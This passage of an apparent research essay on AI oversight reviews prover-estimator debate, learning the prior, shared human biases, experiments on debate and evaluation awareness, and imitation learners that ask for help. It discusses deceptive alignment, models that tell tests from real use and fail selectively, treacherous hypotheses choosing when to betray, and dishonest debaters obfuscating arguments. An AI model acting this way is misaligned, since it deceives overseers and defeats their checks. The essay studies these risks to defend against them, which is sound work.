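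6. In the last round, a person judges the claim directly. The payment works as in step 4, with the person's verdict (1 for true, 0 for false) in place of Bob's new probability.

The actual protocol draws random outcomes from Bob's probabilities, and these payments are the averages.

As an invented example, suppose the question is whether a river is over its banks at two or more of three gauges. The river is over its banks at all three, and Alice says yes. The stakes are 1/4 for the opening, 1/2 for the next round and 1 for the last. If Bob is honest, he gives a probability of 1 throughout, so Alice receives 1/4 at the start and nothing afterwards.

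Suppose instead that Bob lies and gives a probability of 0.2. Alice now receives only 0.05 at the start. She says that 0.2 is too low and splits the claim into one subclaim per gauge. If Bob tells the truth about the gauges, the implied probability jumps from 0.2 to 1, so Alice receives half of 0.8, for a total of 0.45. To keep the implied probability at 0.2, Bob has to give at least one gauge a probability of 0.47 or less. Alice picks that gauge, a person looks at it, and Alice receives at least 0.53, for a total of 0.58 or more. In both cases Bob loses more than the 0.25 he would have lost by being honest.

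Now suppose Alice is dishonest and claims that a certain number has no factors. Bob has run a primality test, so he gives this a probability of zero and Alice receives nothing. She splits the search into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Exactly one does, but neither can tell which. Bob says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This agrees with his first answer, so Alice again receives nothing. Bob's answer gives each subclaim a probability of 0.9, and Alice can pick one and say that this is too low. If a person could check the range at that point, Alice would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time. Her average gain is zero, so Bob has defended the right answer without finding the factor.

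### What the theorem requires

The theorem has two halves, known as completeness and soundness. Let d be the number of times the debate splits a claim, and let ρ measure how sensitive Alice's argument is to errors. Completeness means that an honest Alice with a suitable argument can secure an average payment of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. Soundness means that for any strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob with only modestly more computing power who can limit her average payment to

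(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + a small margin

Alice therefore earns less if she often lies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if Alice chooses a strategy first and Bob responds to it well, in equilibrium she answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small tolerance.

One condition is *stability*. Suppose Bob's probability for each subclaim is wrong by at most some small amount. The argument is ρ-stable if the resulting error in the main claim is at most ρ times that amount. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a literature in which two thirds of the studies find that a drug works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. When a claim needs all of its q subclaims to be true, a single mistake overturns it, and ρ is q.

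The value of ρ greatly affects how many debates are needed for a useful training signal. If each claim splits into ten subclaims and this happens six times, there are a million claims at the bottom. With ρ = 2, training needs on the order of 2^6, or 64, debates. With ρ = 10, it needs on the order of a million, so the protocol has no advantage over checking claims at random.

Alice must also be able to answer the original question and every subclaim that her argument could lead to. The equilibrium result allows stability and this condition to each fail on only a very small share of questions. With ρ = 2 and six splits, guaranteeing 95 per cent accuracy would allow each to fail on at most about one question in 12,800.

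The two debaters must also have similar abilities. A commenter on the summary of the original protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) asked what would happen if one debater, Alice, knew where the flaw was and the other, Bob, did not. Irving replied that the theory assumes both can use the same heuristics, as copies of one model could. He thinks Alice should not be able to hide things from a similar model that can see her reasoning or her context. If she were much stronger, he expects she would find arguments that Bob could not defend against.

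Soundness does not need stability. If Alice has only unstable arguments, she may lose when she is right, but she still can't gain by being wrong. Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should change people's minds much about obfuscation. She had always seen the problem as telling long honest arguments from long dishonest ones, and a protocol can be sound simply by rejecting both. In her view, the 2025 version did not solve the examples from 2020. It does not handle the proof that a primality test is reliable, for example, because that proof fails if any step fails.

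She would prefer a protocol that could recognise when the debaters' concepts let them quickly see which part of an argument contains a mistake. Mathematicians can often judge a proposed lemma this way, but nobody can quickly see whether a given range of numbers contains a factor of a large number.

The theorem shows that a good enough Bob of limited size exists, but it doesn't show that training will find him. The proof constructs his strategy by gradient descent, but each step requires the true answers, so nobody could run the procedure. The bound on Bob's size also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion.

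### Claims about a large world-model

Stability is a serious obstacle to estimating P(z). Because z is a conjunction, a single false statement makes all of it false, so ρ equals the number of parts in each split. At that value of ρ, the protocol does no better than random checking.

The theorem is also about yes-or-no questions, but P(z) is a number. Designers could ask whether log P(z) is above some threshold, but errors too small for a judge to detect in any one statement could still decide the answer, as in the debate Shah proposed.

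Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention the hope that the important problems fall into two classes. For mathematical claims, which depend precisely on every step, debaters could supply proofs that a computer checks. For claims supported by a lot of noisy evidence, they could use prover-estimator debate. P(z) fits neither class well. It depends on every statement, as a proof does, but it rests on human judgements that are too rough for a formal proof.

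Questions about what z implies may be easier. Suppose three chapters of z independently support a forecast that the river will flood, one from snow depth, one from soil moisture and one from past floods. If the forecast needs only two of them to be right, the argument still holds if any one chapter is wrong. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported in 2025 that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, because a majority vote can correct errors.

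But people would need some reason to believe that the evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent, and leave the question open. A large z makes this harder to tell, because three of its chapters might restate the same lesson from the same part of D. The n-way assumption was supposed to handle this dependence.

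The requirement that Alice know the answer may also not be met. If z consists of a network's weights, the network may predict floods well without being able to determine whether a particular statement about its neurons is true. Barnes thinks models may have learned things for which there is no argument people could understand, and even the better protocol she hopes for would not reveal them.

### When the judges share a mistake

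Irving asks two questions about safety. The first is whether every slightly altered version of the full computation, in which people follow every branch, would be safe. Small alterations matter because trained debaters will never reproduce the full computation exactly. The second is whether training for debate produces one of these altered versions. The theorem on prover-estimator debate bears on the second question, and it assumes that the human verdicts at the bottom of the tree are correct.

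A commenter on the protocol asked what would happen if people always rated negative-sounding claims as improbable and positive-sounding claims as probable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue, so she could steer the debate towards claims where this bias helps her. Bob could try to predict the biased verdict instead of the truth. But biased verdicts may contradict each other, so Alice might be able to penalise him either for disagreeing with the judge or for contradicting himself. Irving counts such a bias as a failure of the first part.

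In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving represents the people a method consults as a function H, which gives a distribution of answers to each question, and the method itself as a machine M. M(H), the result of running M with those people's answers, must then be safe. M can deal with random errors by asking more people. If each person is independently wrong 20 per cent of the time, a majority of 25 people is wrong less than once in a thousand. Asking more people doesn't help if they all share a misconception.

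Even a slight shared bias could matter for z. If people overestimated the probability of any statement that sounds scientific by 1 per cent, nobody would notice the error in a single statement, but over a thousand such statements it would multiply the estimated prior by about 21,000. The search for z* would then favour candidates written in that style. Irving hopes that some protocols could tolerate certain classes of systematic error.

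*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and colleagues, 2026) finds the same difficulty in plans to have AI agents do alignment research. Under these plans, people would combine the agents' results into an estimate of the probability that the next model is safe. Ten papers might each give evidence of safety while all relying on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, the papers fail together, and an estimate that treats them as independent is far too confident even if every paper is correct on its own terms. Bowkis and colleagues cite learning the prior as an earlier discussion of this problem.

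They argue that existing oversight methods are not suited to such estimates. Most methods assume that one person can judge each subtask correctly, but experts may still disagree about, say, how relevant an experiment is. The methods also have no satisfactory way to combine probabilities that depend on one another. Debate was designed for deductive arguments, in which the subclaims together settle the main claim.

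Training against human approval makes shared mistakes more harmful, because it removes the errors that reviewers notice, and those that remain tend to be ones they miss. If an agent selected a few key papers, there would be less to combine, but people would have to trust its selection.

### Experiments

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model played Alice and Bob, and stronger models replaced the human judge, deciding by majority vote over several checks. Bob trained after every batch of debates to match the judge's verdicts, and Alice trained after every fifth batch to increase her reward.

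Neither Alice nor Bob learned much in up to 100 rounds of training. Bob's accuracy stayed around 0.6. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour hardly differed from the original model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob gave probabilities near 0.5 even though he had the passage.

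Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and how gradient-based training works, not merely to scale. Their experiment can't establish this, because the models were small, the debates were shallow and the verdicts were noisy. They also trained Bob to match the verdicts, whereas in the theorem he minimises the reward he gives Alice. They did not plant hidden flaws or measure obfuscation, so the experiment shows how hard the protocol is to train, but not whether it resists obfuscated arguments once trained.

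Some earlier positive results may also owe less to oversight than they seemed to. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier studies in which simple oversight methods appeared to work, and found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not. This advantage shrinks as models improve, and people judging claims about a huge z would have little of it.

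The older experiments showed less about large arguments. The amplification experiments of 2018 used short programs in place of people, so they could not show whether people would make systematic errors. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in 2020 and repeatedly changed the rules to stop dishonest tactics. For example, one rule rewarded the debater who had given an event the higher probability if the event happened. If the true chance was 98 per cent, a dishonest debater who claimed 99.99 per cent would beat an honest one 98 per cent of the time. They replaced this rule with one that rewards accurate probabilities. They also deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing which branch to pursue, because dishonest debaters could otherwise keep returning to the same question. None of these changes solved the problem of obfuscated arguments.

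Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposed testing oversight methods on tasks that specialists can do but unaided non-specialists and current AI systems can't. Researchers can then use the specialists' answers to check whether a method has helped the non-specialists reach the truth. Later debate experiments mostly used language models as both debaters and judges, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues see some positive signs in the results on standard datasets.

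Irving thinks the experiments since 2020 have been too underpowered in various ways to detect obfuscation. As a result, researchers have done too little empirical work on the details. Barnes recommends using well-informed, well-trained human judges who study each question closely, and setting a demanding standard, such as reaching the right answer with very high reliability. An experiment designed only to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin needs many examples, so each one has to be quick and shallow.

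Jacob Pfau, a colleague of Irving's at the UK's AI Security Institute, suggested asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters, not the judge, would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. This would test how often stable arguments exist for questions that depend on taste and experience.

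Irving's organisation, Resolution, has since announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. It launched in 2026 as Sequent, with a portfolio of approaches to the safety of artificial superintelligence, and it says scale and automation can increase confidence in alignment. If that confidence comes from automated research, it will depend on combining correlated results.

Bowkis and colleagues propose measuring how well AI agents predict sets of correlated events, which would test their ability to combine dependent judgements. They also suggest a "compactification" of a body of research, in which an agent writes a few new pieces of work that capture the original findings. The score would be how well a second agent, reading only these new pieces, predicts the original conclusions. This closely resembles the search for z, but the score includes only the equivalent of the likelihood. People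 would apply their sense of what is plausible only when they reviewed the finished work.

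## Whether the trained system can still fail

Even if z* is good and people who rely on it answer questions about D* well, they answer only a sample of those questions. A neural network, M_test, learns from the sample and answers the rest, and it has its own inductive bias. One of Christiano's readers asked whether this indirectly brings back the original problem. According to *notes on learning the prior*, the network now relies on its bias only to generalise from the human answers to other questions from the same pool.

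Rohin Shah pointed out that training gives M_test an incentive to generalise as people do, but doesn't ensure that it will. The network might pursue an aim of its own, such as gaining power, and give the answers people would give only as long as that serves its aim. This is the problem of *inner alignment*. A good z* doesn't help, because z* affects which answers people give, not what kind of network learns to reproduce them.

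Shah added that whatever solves inner alignment might also remove the danger from a bad prior. Learning the prior, which may be much harder than ordinary training, would then be unnecessary. Shah's suggestion is plausible for hidden agents, but less so for a network that identifies huskies by the snow. That network has no hidden aim, so a method that only removes hidden aims would leave its snow rule in place.

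### Failures too rare for the sample

Daniel Kokotajlo's example shows how a bad model could get through training even if it can't tell training from use. People label N questions, and the model will later answer 10N more from the same pool. Each time, it gives a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N). If N is 10,000, the rate is 1 in 100,000, and the probability that training shows no failure is

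(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

The probability of at least one failure in the 100,000 later uses is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.63

The model therefore passes training and then fails in use with a probability of about 0.57.

Training barely discourages this behaviour. Suppose it rewards the network for giving a high probability to people's answers. A network that reserves a probability of one in 100,000 for a catastrophic answer loses 0.00001 nats per question, or 0.1 nats over the whole sample. A prior that favours the bad model by 11 per cent offsets this loss.

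Labelling more cases lowers the failure rate that people can rule out, but only slowly. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, they need about 300,000 labelled cases without a failure. To keep the risk of any failure over 100,000 uses below 1 per cent, the rate must be below about 1 in 10 million. Showing that with the same confidence takes about 30 million labelled cases without a failure, or 300 for each use.

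Christiano accepted that random sampling ensures only average quality, so rare failures need a separate remedy. One candidate is adversarial training, in which people or other models look for inputs that make the model fail and add them to the training data. He argued that this search would be useless for D* without learning the prior, because nobody could tell whether an answer was good or bad. He aimed to reduce the problem of the wrong prior to an ordinary robustness problem.

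This is a real gain, but the scheme by itself still gives no assurance against a single disastrous answer. Another reader suggested that a network's computation could exploit a software vulnerability in the computer that trains it. Such a failure could do damage before anyone corrected it.

Adversarial training also can't expose a failure that occurs only under a condition testers can't produce. Evan Hubinger and the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy discussed the example of a model that fails only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048. The model can check proposed factors by multiplying them, but testers don't have the factors to show it. Kosoy argued that testing a system in enough random environments makes it unlikely to fail in use. Hubinger agreed that this might work for random failures but not for conditional ones.

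### When the questions change

The sample and the remaining questions are IID if D* is a fixed list and people choose the sample from it at random. But questions about the coming years arrive over time, and later ones will mention events that had not happened when people labelled the sample. The answers can also change the questions. For example, if a flood forecast leads a dam's operators to change how much water they release, later questions will be about a river that the forecast has altered. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) treats this difficulty as central to imitation.

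While the system is in use, designers could keep picking some of its recent questions at random, having people answer them with z*, and retraining the network on those answers. If they pick the questions only after the network has answered, nothing in a question can reveal whether anyone will check it. This works well when change is gradual, but a sudden change can cause failures before the next round of labels. z* also becomes outdated, because it summarises only the data that people had when they searched for it.

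A model that can distinguish training from use can answer every labelled question perfectly, raising Kokotajlo's 0.90 to 1, and then fail selectively in use rather than at random. Hubinger expects any competitive model to be able to make this distinction, since text from the internet reveals the year and much else about the model's situation. Kosoy suggested removing these clues by training on artificial environments that contain no real-world data. Hubinger doubted that a system trained this way could accomplish much in the real world.

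### How well models recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 language models can distinguish tests from real use. They used 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. After each transcript, they asked the model questions such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need or to be testing it. For each model, they used a fifth of the transcripts to find the best combination of up to five questions from a list of 20. A transcript's score was the share of those questions on which the model judged it to be an evaluation.

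The main result is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. It ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

Li and colleagues also report earlier figures. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and found an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks. The same year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of mentioning being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

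These measurements depend on which model writes the transcripts and how the conversation is formatted. Every model that judged the transcripts rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and the identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates, which are formats for presenting a conversation to the model. The default template gave a substantially higher peak AUROC than the other two.

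Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. But they cite several experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with recognising a test and the models' safety-relevant behaviour changed.

These figures overstate how easily M_test would fool people, because its training questions come from the same pool as the questions in use. If the sample is random, no model can tell training questions from later ones better than chance. The figures matter to the extent that later questions drift away from the sample. Even then, a model could fail without recognising most later questions. Suppose a clue appears in none of the labelled questions but in one later question in a thousand. A model that fails only when the clue is present would pass every test, and the clue would then appear about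 100 times in 100,000 uses.

### Errors that the search for z can exploit

M_prior and M_L, which predict people's ratings during the search for z*, are also neural networks that make mistakes. A rare mistake does more harm in these models than in M_test, because the search favours texts that they overrate.

Suppose M_prior's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 5 nats, and the search compares a million equally plausible texts. The text with the highest rating will be overrated by about 24 nats on average. At the snow rule's 0.05 nats per photograph, this error would matter as much as about 490 photographs.

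The repeated ratings in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* correct these errors when the search reaches them, but this can take many rounds because the search may find other errors after one is corrected. Before accepting z*, people can at least check that their own ratings agree with the model's. They can also study z* for months if necessary, since it is a single object, whereas they can never check all of M_test's answers.

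New ratings don't help when the raters themselves are mistaken. If a text is more persuasive than it should be, people will overrate it every time, and M_prior will correctly predict this. The search may then select the text because it persuades people, even if nobody designed it to. For example, a z that attributes the snow rule to leading dog breeders might seem far more plausible to labellers who know nothing about huskies.

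The data limit this kind of exploitation, since a persuasive text that makes people predict D badly gets a low likelihood. Persuasion matters most when two texts fit D about equally well, which is when the scheme relies on people's judgement. Letting a debater attack the text may expose the trick, but only if the debater can explain what is wrong.

### The argument that imitation is safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had. A system that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person. Because training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from people, Cohen and Hutter think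 that anyone who predicts such an outcome needs to justify every step leading to it.

They reply to six arguments for the opposite view, including the malign-prior argument. The one closest to Shah's objection is *deceptive alignment*. In this scenario, an agent inside the network imitates people during training so that training won't change its goals, then pursues those goals once the system is in use.

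Cohen and Hutter first question whether the agent would have the beliefs this requires. It would have to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its output affects how training changes it, and that its later output will affect the outside world. But until then, its choices will have affected only a short computation that ends when the network gives an answer. A world-model in which its choices affect nothing else is simpler and fits its experience just as well. The agent may know a great deal about the Earth, because it needs that knowledge to predict people, without believing that it can change anything there.

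This reply also depends on an assumption about the agent's prior, since both views fit everything the agent has observed and Cohen and Hutter expect it to prefer the harmless one. Tests of evaluation awareness show that current models can recognise evidence about their situation, but not that agents inside them use that evidence to plan. Those models have also had training beyond imitation, so they are an imperfect test of the claim.

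Cohen and Hutter also reply that the agent couldn't protect itself from training. Some part of the network must work out what a person would do, and during training the agent's only useful contribution is to approve the result. A part that always approves would do this equally well, so gradient descent should replace the agent with something simpler or use its weights for another purpose. The agent can't prevent this, because its only choice is whether to approve the imitation, and that gives it almost no control over how training changes a large number of weights.

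They acknowledge that this depends on the network's architecture, since the same weights might serve both the agent and the imitation. Even then, they expect the agent to decay. They compare it to a network that learns to identify both pictures and sounds, then gradually gets worse at sounds when it trains only on pictures. They say this argument is not conclusive.

The case for safety is also less direct for learning the prior. M_test may have to imitate an *amplified* human, whose abilities could far exceed those of anyone in history, so the fact that nobody has ever taken over the world is weaker evidence of safety. Debate trains its debaters to win, whereas Cohen and Hutter limit their claim to imitation and consider competent agents that plan over the long term a serious extinction risk. Even a system that imitates a person almost perfectly on average can give a catastrophic answer,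 as in Kokotajlo's example.

### A learner that asks when its hypotheses disagree

Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for a different kind of imitation learner, which can ask the person it imitates for help at any time. The guarantee doesn't require IID data or an environment that restarts after mistakes. The learner starts with a prior over hypotheses about how the person acts and updates it whenever the person chooses an action. At each step, it does the following.

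1. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight. It keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
2. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these leading hypotheses assigns to it.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. With the remaining probability, it asks the person to choose.

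Suppose the learner has two leading hypotheses about what a forecaster will say. One gives "flood" a probability of 0.9 and "no flood" 0.1, while the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The learner gives each answer the lower of its two probabilities, so it answers "flood" with probability 0.6 and "no flood" with probability 0.1, and asks the forecaster with the remaining probability of 0.3. If a treacherous leading hypothesis gives probability 1 to a catastrophic answer and the true hypothesis gives that answer probability 0, the lower probability is zero for every answer, so the learner always asks. As long as the true hypothesis is among the leaders, the learner can't choose an action that the person it imitates would never take.

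The main assumption is *realizability*, meaning that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the person exactly. If this hypothesis has prior weight w, and α is smaller than w, it stays among the leaders forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. In that case, the learner's choices converge to the person's. Cohen and colleagues also show that events that would have been very unlikely with the person in charge remain unlikely with the learner, though the bound on their probability falls slowly. This last result requires that the world respond to an action the same way whether the person or the learner chose it.

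The learner asks less and less often, though it may never stop completely. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and A is the number of possible actions, then

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ A × α^(−3) × (24/w + 12)

Since α must be smaller than w, this bound grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. Each extra bit needed to describe the person halves w and makes the bound about 16 times as large.

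In a toy experiment, the learner did far better than this bound suggests. It imitated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients by specifying four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Clients leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The learner had about half a million hypotheses, and α was 10^−14. Over 32,768 steps, it asked the agent about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. With equal prior weights, the bound would be about 2 × 10^50. But the hypothesis set was designed to include the true hypothesis and contained no treacherous ones.

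Cohen and colleagues admit that realizability is infeasible in many settings, because a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. They give no general advice on choosing α, because that requires an estimate of w. They suggest that letting the person act alone for a while at the start could rule out many wrong hypotheses and so reduce the number of questions.

### How many questions treachery would cost

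When Michael Cohen (2021) presented the result in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano argued that it could still require far too many questions. Treacherous hypotheses match the person's answers perfectly until a chosen moment, so the early questions don't rule them out. If one such hypothesis is 100 bits shorter than the true one, adding meaningless bits to it could produce about 2^100 treacherous hypotheses that are all simpler than the truth. Ruling them out one at a time would take 40 trillion years at a billion questions a second. Christiano would not be surprised by a difference of 100 bits in a model of a trillion bits.

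Cohen expected the true hypothesis to be shorter than a treacherous one. A treacherous hypothesis has to work out what the person would do and also when to betray them, so it seems to contain the true hypothesis plus something extra. Christiano replied that part of a program isn't always shorter than the whole, because a short program can generate a longer one and then run it. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* supports him, stating that nobody knows how to prove that a model containing an agent must be more complex than one that simply predicts.

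They also disagreed about when treacherous hypotheses would act. Cohen thought many would choose the same important moments, so a single question could expose them all. Christiano answered that a competent one would avoid a moment when the learner was almost certain to ask, and choose a slightly less valuable one with a better chance of success.

Kosoy sketched a rule for asking fewer questions when there are two possible answers and every hypothesis is certain of one of them. The rule assumes that the treacherous hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε. The learner answers only if the hypotheses that favour one answer outweigh the others by more than ε, and otherwise it asks. Removing every treacherous hypothesis would then leave the answer unchanged. Christiano agreed that this settles how many questions the learner needs in the simplified case. But that number still depends on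 ε/δ, where δ is a lower bound on the true hypothesis's prior weight, and he thought there was a significant chance that this ratio is 2^100 or more. He also wondered whether waiting for a person is always safe, since many systems might stop to ask at the same time.

Hubinger's main objection was that gradient descent doesn't keep a weighted set of hypotheses. It is more like a search for one good hypothesis, so the true hypothesis's predictions may never be available to contradict those of a treacherous one. He first thought the paper assumed the inner alignment problem away, but withdrew this after Shah explained that Bayesian updating can itself select a treacherous hypothesis, and that the paper's algorithm makes such a hypothesis unlikely to succeed. Hubinger still thought most of the danger comes from the ways gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating.

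Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and asking a person whenever the networks disagree. Hubinger replied that networks trained by the same process tend to behave alike, and that larger networks are probably even more alike. If every network has learned the same mistake, they will all give the same wrong answer and the system won't ask a person.
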